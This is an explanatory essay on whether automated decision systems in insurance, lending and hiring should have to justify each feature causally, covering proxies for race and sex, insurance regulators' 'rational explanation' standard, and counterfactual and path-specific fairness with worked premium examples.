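# Requiring a causal justification for every feature an automated decision system relies on

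## What a causal justification for a feature is

Automated decision systems set insurance premiums, approve or refuse loans, rank job applicants and select benefit claims for inspection. Many of them contain a learned model, a formula that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. The model uses pieces of information about a person, called features, to predict an outcome, called the target, such as whether a borrower will default or how much a driver's claims will cost.

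A causal justification for a feature explains why that feature is related to the target. It identifies the causes and effects, the steps that connect them, and the evidence for them. Without one, a company can only point to past data showing that people with the feature defaulted or crashed more often than people without it. Whether such data is enough is an old dispute in insurance, and the use of learned models has spread it to lending, hiring and public administration. The dispute is sharpest when a feature has some link to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose use in decisions the law restricts.

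For example, one car insurer's model uses a driver's annual mileage, marital status, postcode and credit score to predict the cost of their claims in the coming year. The application form does not ask about race, and the insurer keeps sex out of the model.

### How a feature comes to predict claims

Training starts from old policies, each with the driver's four features and the claims that followed. An algorithm adjusts the formula until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded claims. If drivers in one postcode cost more than drivers elsewhere who look the same on the other three features, a formula that charges for the postcode fits better, and the algorithm keeps the charge regardless of the reason for the difference. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that some algorithms will use any feature that has even a small association with the target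 given the others, so the formula may end up using every available feature slightly.

Mileage predicts car insurance claims because it causes them, since more time on the road means more chances to crash. It is harder to explain why credit scores predict claims. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a US Federal Trade Commission report to Congress, drew on policies from 2000 and 2001. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the tenth of customers with the lowest scores as on the tenth with the highest. After adjustment for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. One proposed explanation is that prudent people both pay their bills on time and drive cautiously or look after their cars. In that case, the score and the claims share a cause, and neither affects the other.

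Postcode may predict claims because traffic and theft vary by area, but it may also do so because it stands in for race. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) recounts that after American law banned rating by race, insurers and lenders began to mark out areas by who lived in them, and that a federal survey in the 1960s found many institutions refusing to serve mostly black districts. A learned model can have the same effect without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose training data omit skin colour and whose system predicts default from postcode instead.

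Marital status is the hardest of the four to place, and insurers have had to defend its use in court. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car-insurance quotes, found that married and widowed drivers fared slightly worse than others. It suggests that marital status stands in for age, since young drivers have more accidents. This shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a correlation, but the explanation fits the finding poorly because married and widowed people are generally older than single people.

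### Drawing the causes

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) sets out the standard tools for distinguishing such cases. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. A small graph for the insurer has five variables. Arrows run from sex to annual mileage and from mileage to claims. Arrows also run from prudence, which no form records, to the credit score and to claims. No arrow joins the credit score to claims.

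In this graph, mileage is a mediator, a variable through which one variable (sex) affects another (claims). Prudence is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside rather than just observe it. Suppose that half of all drivers are prudent, and that prudent drivers never have low scores and never claim. Each of the remaining drivers has a one-in-three chance of a low score and, independently, a one-in-three chance of a claim. Across the whole population, the chance of a claim is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among drivers with low scores it is 1/3, because only imprudent drivers have low scores. Now suppose a fault at the credit bureau gives every driver a low score. The chance of a claim stays at 1/6, since nobody drives any differently. In symbols, P(claim | low score) = 1/3, while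 P(claim | do(low score)) = 1/6, where "do" marks the intervention. (The arithmetic comes from a toy model of exercise, weight and heart disease in Barocas and colleagues.) Credit files do contain errors, and the FTC names them as the starkest case of a bad record that has nothing to do with driving.

The meaning of a statistical comparison also depends on the arrows. If an insurer could measure prudence and compared high and low scorers of equal prudence, the difference in their claims would vanish in this graph, as it should, because the score has no effect on claims. If the insurer compares men and women of equal mileage, the difference between the sexes also vanishes, but here the comparison has removed a real effect that runs through mileage. Plaintiffs in American class actions of the 1980s relied on a graph of this shape. According to Barry and Charpentier, they argued that women claimed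 less because they drove less, so mileage was the legitimate variable and sex only a biased approximation to it.

A causal graph is a set of assumptions, and one correlation will often fit several graphs. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher accepted that smokers had more lung cancer, but proposed that a confounding genetic make-up inclined people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Partly because of that controversy, life insurers left smoking out of their mortality tables until the 1980s. Frederick Hoffman, whose 1896 book was supported by the insurer Prudential, made the opposite mistake when he treated the higher mortality of black Americans as an innate effect of race, where others would have looked for social and environmental causes. Barry and Charpentier conclude from such cases that calling a variable causal is often a judgement of its time more than a scientific proof. The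 smoking case partly weakens their conclusion, since further evidence did settle the question after decades.

### Three questions in one word

A regulator who asks whether the credit score is "causal" may want to know any of three things.

One question is whether the feature affects the outcome in the world. For drivers, this means asking whether they would claim more if something lowered their scores but nothing else in their lives changed. Only evidence about drivers can answer this, and the FTC found very little. Besides prudence, it considered that money trouble might distract drivers, that people short of cash might file small claims which others would absorb, that low scorers might drive more miles, and that they might spend less on maintenance. In each of these explanations, the score is a marker of something else. The FTC could test only the one about maintenance. If poor maintenance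 were the main reason, the link between scores and claims should be much weaker for new cars, which have had no time to deteriorate. Low scorers cost 1.81 times as much as high scorers among the oldest cars, 1.64 times among middle-aged cars and 1.68 times among the newest. Maintenance may therefore explain a little of the link, but cannot explain most of it. The FTC declined to choose among the other explanations.

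Whether the feature affects the model's output is a separate question. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone can change its output. Formally, a model m relies on a feature if m(x, p) ≠ m(x, p′) for some values p and p′ of the feature and some values x of the other inputs. Anyone who can run the model can look for such values without knowing anything about why people crash.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analyse quotes that come close to this experiment. The news organisation ProPublica had collected 2017 premiums from 34 Illinois insurers for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry, at addresses across the state. Only the address varied, so the price differences show that the insurers' pricing relied on location. In areas where at least half the residents were not white,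 the teacher would have paid $34 to $158 a year more than in white areas of comparable risk, depending on the insurer. The industry objected that the measure of risk, an average loss cost for each area, was a poor substitute for each insurer's own risk model. That objection concerns whether the higher prices track real losses and doesn't affect the finding that pricing relied on location.

Trying values one by one is laborious for a model with thousands of inputs. Feature attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs as credit or blame, are meant to be a shortcut. A feature can also affect the output without the model relying on it. Suppose the insurer deletes postcode from the model but keeps mileage, and a driver moves to a village with a long commute. The move raises the driver's mileage and therefore the premium, even though the model does not rely on postcode. Tschantz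 separates an input's influence inside the model from its total effect, which includes its effect on other inputs, and shows that each can occur without the other.

The remaining question is how the person came to have the feature, and whether a protected attribute played a part. The FTC found that African Americans and Hispanics were heavily overrepresented among the lowest scores. Adding scores to its models raised the predicted risk of African Americans by 10% on average and that of Hispanics by 4.2%, and lowered that of non-Hispanic whites by 1.6%. The FTC noted that some people have thin credit files because mainstream lenders offer little where they live. A gap between groups is a reason to ask whether race had a causal role, though it does not by itself prove that it did.

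The credit score probably has no effect on anyone's driving, but the model relies on it, and race may have helped to shape it. Mileage does cause claims, and sex may influence it, but if the insurer collects mileage and the trained formula happens to give it no weight, it has no effect on the premium. A company that answers one of these three questions well has not answered the others, and much of the disagreement about causal justification comes from people who have different questions in mind. Those who care most about whether a protected attribute influences a feature often go on to ask about path-specific effects, the parts of the attribute's influence that travel along chosen routes in the graph.

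### What counts as a proxy

In the broadest sense, a proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Writers who need a more exact definition fall into three groups.

The simplest definition of a proxy, used for instance in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), is any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. This definition needs no causal graph, but as Tschantz observes, nearly every interesting feature correlates a little with race or sex, so an auditor could call almost any of them a proxy. The definition therefore needs a threshold, but a fixed percentage affects large and small groups differently. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, of the lending company Upstart, considers a rule that flags a feature if some range of its values picks out people who are 95% likely to belong to a protected group.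 If the group makes up half the population, those values must be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. If it makes up 3%, they must be about 614 times as common, so the rule would miss most proxies for small minorities. Sharma proposes fixing that ratio instead and letting the percentage vary with the size of the group.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute in the causal graph that the analyst has chosen to label as a proxy. A descendant is a variable that the attribute affects, directly or through other variables. Their motive is practical, since nobody can intervene on a person's race, but an experimenter can change the name or the address on a form. A drawback is that the definition excludes features that correlate with the attribute only because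 they share a cause with it. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, describe a hiring model that scores the vocabulary of application letters. If education shapes vocabulary and also weakens religious belief, vocabulary will correlate with religion, and the model may disadvantage believers even though religion does not affect vocabulary.

The last camp asks why the feature is useful. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz call a feature a proxy when it predicts the outcome because the protected attribute does, a definition that Weerts and colleagues restate in causal graphs. Suppose women drive more carefully than men and the insurer has no measure of care. Part-time work might then predict fewer claims simply because part-time workers are more often women. A common test is to add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the suspect feature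 loses weight. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increase in African Americans' predicted risk from using credit scores fell from 10% to 8.9%. The FTC took the 1.1-point difference as the size of the proxy effect. The test's result can depend on the formula for statistical error and on the algorithm. When Huang and Hooker applied the test to the 34 Illinois insurers, with the area's average loss cost as the suspect feature, the usual formula flagged none and a corrected one flagged 16. Tschantz warns that some algorithms split the weight between any two inputs that carry the same information, regardless of which one matters.

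Sharma objects that definitions of this kind depend on the target, so the same feature can be a proxy in one model but not in another. That dependence may be a merit. Tschantz describes a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which correlates with race. A model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is plainly not using it as a proxy for race.

The three definitions of a proxy classify annual mileage differently. Suppose mileage depends on sex, as hours driven do in the simulated portfolio of *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026). Under the correlation definition, mileage is a proxy for sex. Under the descent definition, it is a candidate because sex affects it, and the analyst must decide whether to call it a proxy. Under the usefulness definition, it is not a proxy, because it would predict claims just as well in a portfolio that contained only women.

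### Four positions on the demand

The first position is that the insurer should give a causal account of every feature its model relies on and drop any feature that lacks one. The second is that the insurer should defend each causal path by which race or sex affects the premium, rather than each feature. The third is that a feature that reliably improves the prediction of claims needs no further justification. The fourth is to test the results rather than the inputs, by checking who pays more and whether another model would serve the insurer as well with a smaller gap between groups.

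## The case for demanding a causal account of every feature

DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, proposes that people who make decisions about others treat every measurable property as "guilty until proven innocent". They would use a property only if they knew in detail how it was linked to the outcome and that the link was ethically neutral. An insurer that cannot explain why credit scores predict claims would therefore have to leave the scores out, however well they predict.

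DeDeo's example is a fund that wants to give scholarships to the students most likely to graduate. Suppose physical fitness improves the prediction. Perhaps persistent students train hard, which makes them fit, and their persistence also gets them through college. Or perhaps fit students grew up near playgrounds and coaches because their families had money, and the money is what helps them later. Both accounts fit the correlation, but if the second is true, the fund is choosing rich students while believing it is choosing persistent ones. DeDeo's suggested check is that if fitness matters only as a sign of persistence, and handball takes as much persistence as squash, the fund should not prefer a squash player from Manhattan to a handball player from the Bronx.

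Even if fitness predicts graduation because it reflects persistence, that might not justify using it, because a persistent student who is poor may have nowhere to train. DeDeo thinks the fund might then drop fitness, or compare students only with others of similar means. The fund therefore needs to know both why fitness bears on graduation and how each student came to be fit, and it can't learn either from a method that shows which inputs a model relied on.

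DeDeo accepts that ethical limits on prediction may mean more unpaid mortgages and more wasted scholarships, and compares this to the presumption of innocence, which lets some guilty people go free. But he offers the proposal only as "one solution", and later says that giving up modern data science is no more acceptable than tolerating discrimination. He would also let doctors use a difference in complications between two groups of transplant patients to pick the best candidates from each group, even without knowing its cause. This exception suggests that the case for causal accounts is strongest where a decision rewards people or holds something against them.

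### A hiring model that may only detect species

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) make a narrower demand in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, which takes the form of a fictional court opinion. The case is set in an invented state of animals, where American employment law applies and discrimination by species counts as race discrimination. The police department trains a model on its personnel files after the officer in charge deletes species from them. The files hold thousands of facts about each officer, including credit score, best time over 100 metres and favourite pop song. The model predicts an index of job performance that the court accepts as a fair measure, and the department hires applicants whose predicted index is at least 120. Before the department used the model, the share of herbivores among new officers matched their share of applicants. Since then, almost every new officer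 has been a carnivore, and nobody can explain why the model works.

Four officers stand for the whole of the training data:

| Officer | Group | Job performance | Model score | Passes the threshold of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 | No |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 | No |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 | Yes |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 | Yes |

The model's scores are right on average: the two officers who score 100 have a mean performance of (50 + 150)/2 = 100, and the two who score 150 have a mean of (100 + 200)/2 = 150. Across all four, the correlation between score and performance is about 0.45. But both herbivores have one score and both carnivores have the other, so the score adds nothing for anyone who already knows an officer's group, that is, E(performance | score, group) = E(performance | group). The model misses the 100-point difference within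 each group, and the threshold admits Bert but excludes Charles, who does the job better. A model that used only home addresses, and gave 150 to the two neighbourhoods where Bert and Denise live, would produce the same scores.

The model might be a stand-in for species, or its features might measure real abilities that happen to be unevenly spread across species. The fictional supreme court objects that the department has not shown which is true. It reverses the decision of a lower court, which had found the correlation sufficient and had told the herbivores' lawyers to propose an equally accurate and less discriminatory alternative to an algorithm they had not built and did not understand.

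Under the court's rule, the plaintiffs must first show a disparate impact. If they do, an employer that selects people with an algorithmically derived model has to show that the model's scores explain job performance as well as correlate with it. An employer owes no such explanation if its model has no disparate impact, or if its own staff designed the selection procedure, since it can ask them. The court prefers a full causal explanation that traces the steps from the features to performance, but does not hold that one is "absolutely required".

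The opinion is vague about what else would be enough, because it also rejects purely statistical validation. One possibility is evidence that the scores predict performance among herbivores and carnivores separately. Such evidence would largely answer the court's worry without explaining any mechanism, but the model would fail this test on the four officers in the table.

The explanation also need not show that the feature is itself a cause. Grimmelmann and Westreich imagine evidence that fast songs motivate officers to exercise, which helps them catch criminals. They then consider the reverse, that already motivated officers prefer fast songs. In that case musical taste does not improve policing, but the department has learned that motivation matters and can try to measure it directly. Similarly, good evidence that prudence explains both credit scores and insurance claims would count in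 the insurer's favour, and might also point to a better feature.

The court puts the burden on the department because the department has the data, the model and the results, and the applicants have none of them. What the department knew is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by failing to examine its model closely. It may keep the model secret, but then it cannot defend itself by citing the model's accuracy. This demands much less than DeDeo's default. An unexplained feature in a model that treats groups alike would pass, and only employers whose results already give grounds for suspicion would have to explain a feature.

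### How much explanation is enough

The strictest standard would be proof of causation, meaning evidence that changing the feature would change the outcome. Annual mileage would probably meet this standard, but credit scores would almost certainly fail, because every explanation the FTC considered treats the score as a marker of something else. Neither DeDeo nor Grimmelmann and Westreich ask for this much, since in their examples fitness and musical taste can be acceptable as signs of character.

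American insurance regulators settled on a weaker requirement than a causal account. In most states an insurer files its pricing rules with the state regulator, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) issues guidance on how to review them. The glossary of the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) defines a "rational explanation" as a "plausible narrative" that connects a variable with real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to the risk of loss. The explanation "does not require strict proof of causality", but an educated layperson should find it easy to follow, and it should give enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". According to the NAIC, such an explanation helps a regulator defend an approved price to a consumer, a legislator or the press, and makes it less likely that the variable's correlation with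 losses is a fluke of one dataset or period.

In a rate review, the regulator asks the insurer to explain how each rating variable relates to the risk of loss, including how it relates to consumers' behaviour. The model's results should also match the direction that the explanation predicts. For example, if the insurer says that long commutes cause crashes, a model that gives lower rates to long-distance commuters needs further review. The white paper is guidance and does not change any state's law. It leaves the question of how much causation matters, compared with correlation, to possible later guidance.

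The standard became more prominent in 2025. The NAIC task force adopted a Model Review Manual on 4 November, with one abstention, according to the minutes of the *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025). The manual's revised checklists, circulated with the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), list a rational explanation for every modelled variable as "Essential Information". NAIC staff request this information before they write a full initial assessment. The checklists apply this standard to generalised linear models, the standard tool of insurance pricing, as well as to penalised regressions and tree-based models.

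The checklist for neural networks has no such item. It calls for plots that divide the network's output among its inputs, and for a statement of whether a person could reproduce the prediction from an objective list of criteria. One practical reason for the difference is that much of the checklist concerns networks that classify photographs, such as photographs of roofs, and nobody can give a reason for each pixel. Even so, the demand for reasons is weakest for the models that are hardest to understand.

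The June 2025 draft of the NAIC's *Model Review Manual* also limits what a review can achieve. The association's staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or a variable, and they do not test for disparate impact or for correlation with unlawful characteristics. Those decisions stay with the states. The insurance standard applies to every variable, whether or not there is a gap between groups. But Grimmelmann and Westreich's court would want to be shown that race plays no part, whereas a rational explanation could satisfy the insurance standard without showing this.

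A dispute at the November meeting illustrates what the demand can catch. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania complained that insurers put customers in a class called "unknown" whenever an outside data vendor returns nothing, even if the vendor's system was down or somebody had mistyped a name. In one filing, the vendor had no score for 45% of policies. In another, the price for an "unknown" territory was more than 1,000% higher than for a known one, and the state had to raise the matter three times before the insurer removed it. Insurers say the class is informative about risk. According to the NAIC minutes, McKenney replied that an insurer charging two customers different prices should be able to identify a difference between them. An outage at the vendor has no bearing on how a customer drives. An industry representative warned regulators against writing rules for extreme cases, and Missouri's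 representative saw no need for the task force to go further.

Bank regulators had a shorter standard much earlier. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring that Grimmelmann and Westreich quote and endorse. The agency would accept a variable as a business necessity if it was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness". The quoted requirement is slightly weaker than the insurance standard because it doesn't specify how confident anyone must be that the relationship is real.

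Correlation alone ranks lowest. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures allow an employer to validate a test by showing that its results are statistically related to job performance, generally at the 0.05 level of significance. The fictional police department meets that standard, but the court prefers the two other kinds of validation in the guidelines. An employer can have applicants perform a sample of the job itself, which leaves little room for species to affect the result. Or it can identify a characteristic that matters for the job and show that the test measures it.

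The credit score fails the strictest of these four standards and probably passes the other three. Requiring a "causal justification" can therefore ban credit scoring in insurance or just make insurers add a paragraph to a filing, depending on which standard the regulator chooses.

### Three moral arguments

Judith Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) is a well-known source for the idea that evidence should be causally connected to the case at hand. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and the only evidence of whose taxi it was is that Red Cab runs six of the ten taxis in town. Red Cab is more likely than not to be responsible, but a verdict against it on that basis seems wrong. Testimony from a witness who saw a red taxi would be different, because the taxi's colour would have caused the testimony. The size of Red Cab's fleet has no such connection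 to the accident. A careful driver with a low credit score can similarly complain that the insurer has evidence about other people but none about this driver.

Taken literally, though, the argument excludes far too much. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, call evidence diagnostic if the outcome causes it, as a burglary causes footprints, and predictive if it points forward to the outcome, as a violent childhood may point to later crime. They think that even a criminal court would be too restricted if it could hear only diagnostic evidence. An insurer could use no evidence, since next year's accident cannot have caused anything on this year's application form. A looser version of the argument avoids this problem by requiring only that a feature be causally tied to something about the driver that affects risk. A speeding conviction qualifies,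 because the habits that led to it also cause crashes. A credit score qualifies too if the driver's prudence explains it, so we cannot tell whether the argument permits credit scores until we know what explains them.

Di Bello and colleagues propose a principle of their own, causal equal protection. It holds that nobody should face a higher risk of a mistaken decision because of a protected or socially salient characteristic. Let A be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let Y be 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the court convicts. For each value a of A, define the risk of conviction as

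r(a) = P(C = 1 | do(A = a, Y = 0)).

The principle requires that r(1) = r(0). Both are risks for innocent defendants, because the intervention sets Y to 0. Setting Y to 0 removes any influence that group membership has on convictions through actual guilt. Any remaining influence must be the same for both groups.

The principle gives only limited support to requiring a causal account of every feature. Suppose a court treats childhood exposure to violence as evidence of guilt, and such exposure really does contribute to crime. The feature has a causal account, but if discrimination and neglect expose minority children to more violence, innocent minority defendants run a greater risk of conviction because of their group, which violates the principle. Now suppose a court relies on age in a county where Muslims happen to be younger than Christians because of patterns of migration. Religion does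 not affect anyone's age, so using age does not violate the principle on grounds of religion, even if nobody can explain why young people commit more violent crime. A causal account of the feature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy the principle. The principle concerns how group membership influences the decision, which is closer to what people who judge causal paths care about. Di Bello and colleagues also limit their argument to trials and leave open whether it extends to other decisions.

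Another argument is that a decision should hold against people only what they can control. According to the NAIC, one benefit of predictive models is that they can give consumers incentives to control and reduce their losses. But changing a feature reduces losses only if that feature affects them. A driver who cuts annual mileage to save money will also have fewer accidents, while one who repairs a credit score may be no safer.

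Barbara Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), a sociological study of the American controversy over credit scores in car insurance, found that insurers presented the correlation between scores and crashes as justification enough, but lawmakers wanted to know why it existed. The lawmakers were troubled that the scores grouped people who had been careless with money with people who had fallen into debt through illness, divorce or job loss. Some states went on to require exceptions for such events. The study is good evidence that people ask for reasons even when they accept that a prediction is accurate, but it cannot show that they are right to. The lawmakers' question was also partly about blame, which an explanation of why people with low scores crash more often would not settle.

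People also cannot control some features that affect an outcome, and can control others that don't. Nobody controls their age, which may affect driving, while a police applicant can easily change a declared favourite song. Di Bello and colleagues describe a burglar who left footprints in US men's size 10. Only innocent people with that shoe size risk a wrongful conviction, and they did not choose their feet, yet it is not unfair for the court to consider the prints. Di Bello and colleagues also imagine people who choose a modest income for cultural reasons, and think a court would still wrong them by treating low income as evidence of guilt. Control is therefore a reason for an insurer to prefer causes that people can change when it has a choice, but it does not justify a general ban on features without a causal account.

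The remaining argument is that people are owed reasons. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions, so that reasonably competent members of the community can tell whether they are being governed legitimately. This duty is owed to the whole community, and Lazar regards it as compatible with an individual right to explanation, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has defended. The duty clearly covers a public agency that selects benefit claims for inspection. It is less clear that it covers one car insurer among many, although Lazar lists insurance pricing and credit decisions among the ways companies use AI to exercise power over people's prospects.

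But a duty to give reasons does not by itself require causal reasons. A lender who says "we refused you because past borrowers with your score often defaulted" has given a true reason. Anyone who finds it inadequate must also claim that correlation alone cannot justify treating a person worse. Grimmelmann and Westreich come close to that claim when they discuss the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires disclosure of the main factors that lowered a credit score. They point out that a lender could comply by citing the phase of the moon. Most people would feel they were still owed something, it seems because nothing connects the moon to repaying a loan.

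### Plausible stories are cheap

Lazar insists that an explanation should produce justified understanding, not just a feeling of understanding. The demand for causal accounts is most vulnerable on this point, and Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas develop the objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model may be too complex for anyone to read, or it may be readable and still contain rules that make no intuitive sense. Calls for explanation often assume that people can judge by intuition which rules are justified once they see them. But learned models are useful partly because they find relationships that nobody had guessed. People who rely on intuition may reject those relationships and accept a familiar falsehood. Selbst and Barocas would also have developers document how they built a model and why they made their choices.

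The history of insurance supports this. Any of the FTC's explanations for the link between credit scores and claims would have passed as a "plausible narrative", including poor maintenance, which turned out to explain little. An insurer supported Hoffman's theory that race itself shortened lives. NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, made a related complaint about the 2025 checklists. It told the NAIC that rational explanations would bring subjective bias into an analytical process, but the drafters kept the item.

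The best reply is to ask for more than plausibility. An explanation of a feature usually implies something else that an investigator can test. If maintenance explained the link between credit scores and claims, the link should have been much weaker among new cars. If fitness signals persistence, handball should predict as well as squash does. Grimmelmann and Westreich ask for "empirically validated evidence" that fast songs lead officers to exercise, so a plausible story about music would not satisfy them. The NAIC's check on the direction of the relationship is a weak version of such a test, and it tests very little if the insurer writes the explanation after seeing the results.

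That addition makes the demand much harder to satisfy with made-up explanations, but it also makes it expensive to meet. Even the FTC, with insurers' policy data and the powers of a federal agency, had to leave most of its explanations untested. Few lenders or employers could do better for a model with hundreds of inputs. If features with untested explanations had to be removed, as DeDeo's default implies, some accurate and harmless ones would be lost. Insurers reply that a reliable correlation with losses is enough to justify using a feature.

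Explaining every feature may also not be enough to explain the model. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade body, told the NAIC that insurers' tree-based models can combine hundreds or thousands of trees. In such a model, the effect of postcode on the premium can depend on mileage, age and credit score. An insurer might have sound evidence about each of the four features and still be unable to say why one particular combination costs so much. DeDeo similarly argues that knowing how a model combines its variables does not explain why that combination predicts well. Demanding a tested explanation of each feature is realistic for simple models with a few dozen features. Companies with more complex models would have to switch to simpler ones or explain only the features that contribute most to a gap between groups. Grimmelmann and Westreich's court suggests roughly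 the second option when it invites the police department to start with the factors that carry the most weight.

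## The case for judging causal paths rather than features

An applicant's sex can affect the result of a strength test. A construction firm may have a good reason to use that result in hiring, but an accounting firm does not. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use cases like this to argue that discrimination depends on the causal path by which a protected attribute affects a decision. The test can't be judged fair or unfair on its own, because whether the path from sex to test result to job offer is fair can depend on the job.

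An insurer that accepts this view has to trace how sex or race influences the premium and defend every path that it leaves open.

### Counterfactual fairness

The strictest version of this view leaves no path open. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different, with everything this would have changed allowed to change. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts, U the background factors that no recorded variable causes, and Ŷ the prediction. For a person with A = a and X = x, the requirement is

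P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides describe the same person, with the same record. The only difference is the value to which A is set.

Suppose an insurer's records fit two equations, M = 10 + 4A + u and P = 0.3 + 0.4A + v, where A is 0 for women and 1 for men, M is annual mileage in thousands, and P is an occupation score that the insurer treats as a sign of risk. The terms u and v are individual differences within each sex and average zero. The premium in dollars is 200 + 10M + 50P, so an average woman pays 200 + 100 + 15 = $315 and an average man pays 200 + 140 + 35 = $375.

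One man drives 16,000 miles a year, has an occupation score of 0.6 and pays $390. Computing his counterfactual premium takes three steps. The first, abduction, infers his background terms from his record, giving u = 16 − 14 = 2 and v = 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The second, action, sets A to 0 and leaves u and v unchanged. The third, prediction, recomputes everything that depends on A. As a woman, he would have driven 12,000 miles a year, scored 0.2 and paid $330. The two premiums differ by $60, so the pricing formula is not counterfactually fair.

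A premium of 315 + 10u + 50v would be fair in this sense, but a woman could pay more than a man who drives the same distance. Suppose both drive 14,000 miles and have the average occupation score for their sex. That mileage is normal for the man and 4,000 above normal for the woman, so he would pay $315 and she would pay $355. Under full counterfactual fairness, people pay extra for driving more than is usual for their sex, which many people would find less fair than charging by the mile.

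The insurer also has to know each driver's sex to compute u. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let car colour be X = αA + βU and accidents be Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. A model that uses only colour will overcharge that race. A linear model that uses both colour and race learns the formula (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which equals γU, the effect of aggressiveness alone. Race therefore has no overall effect on what anyone pays, even though the second model relies on it.

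The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but race and sex affect so much that few useful features may remain. Kusner and colleagues therefore estimate hidden background factors. Using a survey of 21,790 American law students, they inferred a hidden variable, which they called knowledge, from test scores and earlier grades after allowing for race and sex. They then predicted first-year grades from this variable, with some loss of accuracy. They concede that data cannot fully confirm the equations behind such estimates, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and even the same experimental results.

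Another difficulty is that the outcome itself may depend on the protected attribute. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who then default on loans more often. Under counterfactual fairness, a lender that knew exactly who would default could not use that knowledge, because some of those borrowers would not have defaulted had they belonged to another group. Silva (2024), one of the inventors of the definition, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this is a serious worry. Silva imagines a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A fair prediction leaves the owner's real risk of failure unchanged, so a loan might not help the owner. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of failure, which is a reasonable policy but one that no lender can adopt alone.

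### Dividing the gap among paths

Most writers in this tradition would let some influences through. To compute a path-specific effect, the analyst sets the attribute to one value along the chosen routes and to the other value everywhere else. Write M(1) for the average man's mileage, M(0) for the average woman's, and likewise for P. The effect of sex on the premium through occupation is then

E[Y(M(0), P(1))] − E[Y(M(0), P(0))] = 335 − 315 = $20.

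The same calculation for mileage gives 355 − 315 = $40, and the two effects add up to the full $60 gap. If the insurer may charge for mileage but not for the influence of sex on occupation, it lowers the average man's premium by $20, to $355. Full counterfactual fairness removes all $60. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) states formally that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness when the forbidden set contains every path.

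The parts add up because a mile costs $10 regardless of the driver's job. Learned models often contain interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the insurer adds a term 5MP, so that miles cost more in riskier occupations:

| Mileage typical of | Occupation typical of | Original premium | Premium with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | $315 | $330 |
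| Men | Women | $355 | $376 |
| Women | Men | $335 | $370 |
| Men | Men | $375 | $424 |

The gap is now $94. Changing mileage alone adds $46 and changing occupation alone adds $40, which leaves $8 that arises only when both change. If the insurer subtracts the $40, the average man pays $384, but if it gives him women's typical occupation score, he pays $376. An analyst can make the parts add up to $94 by changing mileage first and then occupation, but reversing the order gives a different split. The data don't determine who should pay the $8, so a rule that permits one path and forbids another must also specify the order.

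There are also several ways to remove a forbidden effect. Nabi and Shpitser limit the size of the effect when fitting the model, then average over the variables that carry it. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that averaging discards legitimate information about individuals. They instead correct each person's value, which in the original linear example means subtracting $20. The man who pays $390 has a safer job than most men, and his corrected price of $370 still reflects that. He would pay $375 if the insurer gave everyone the women's average score of 0.3.

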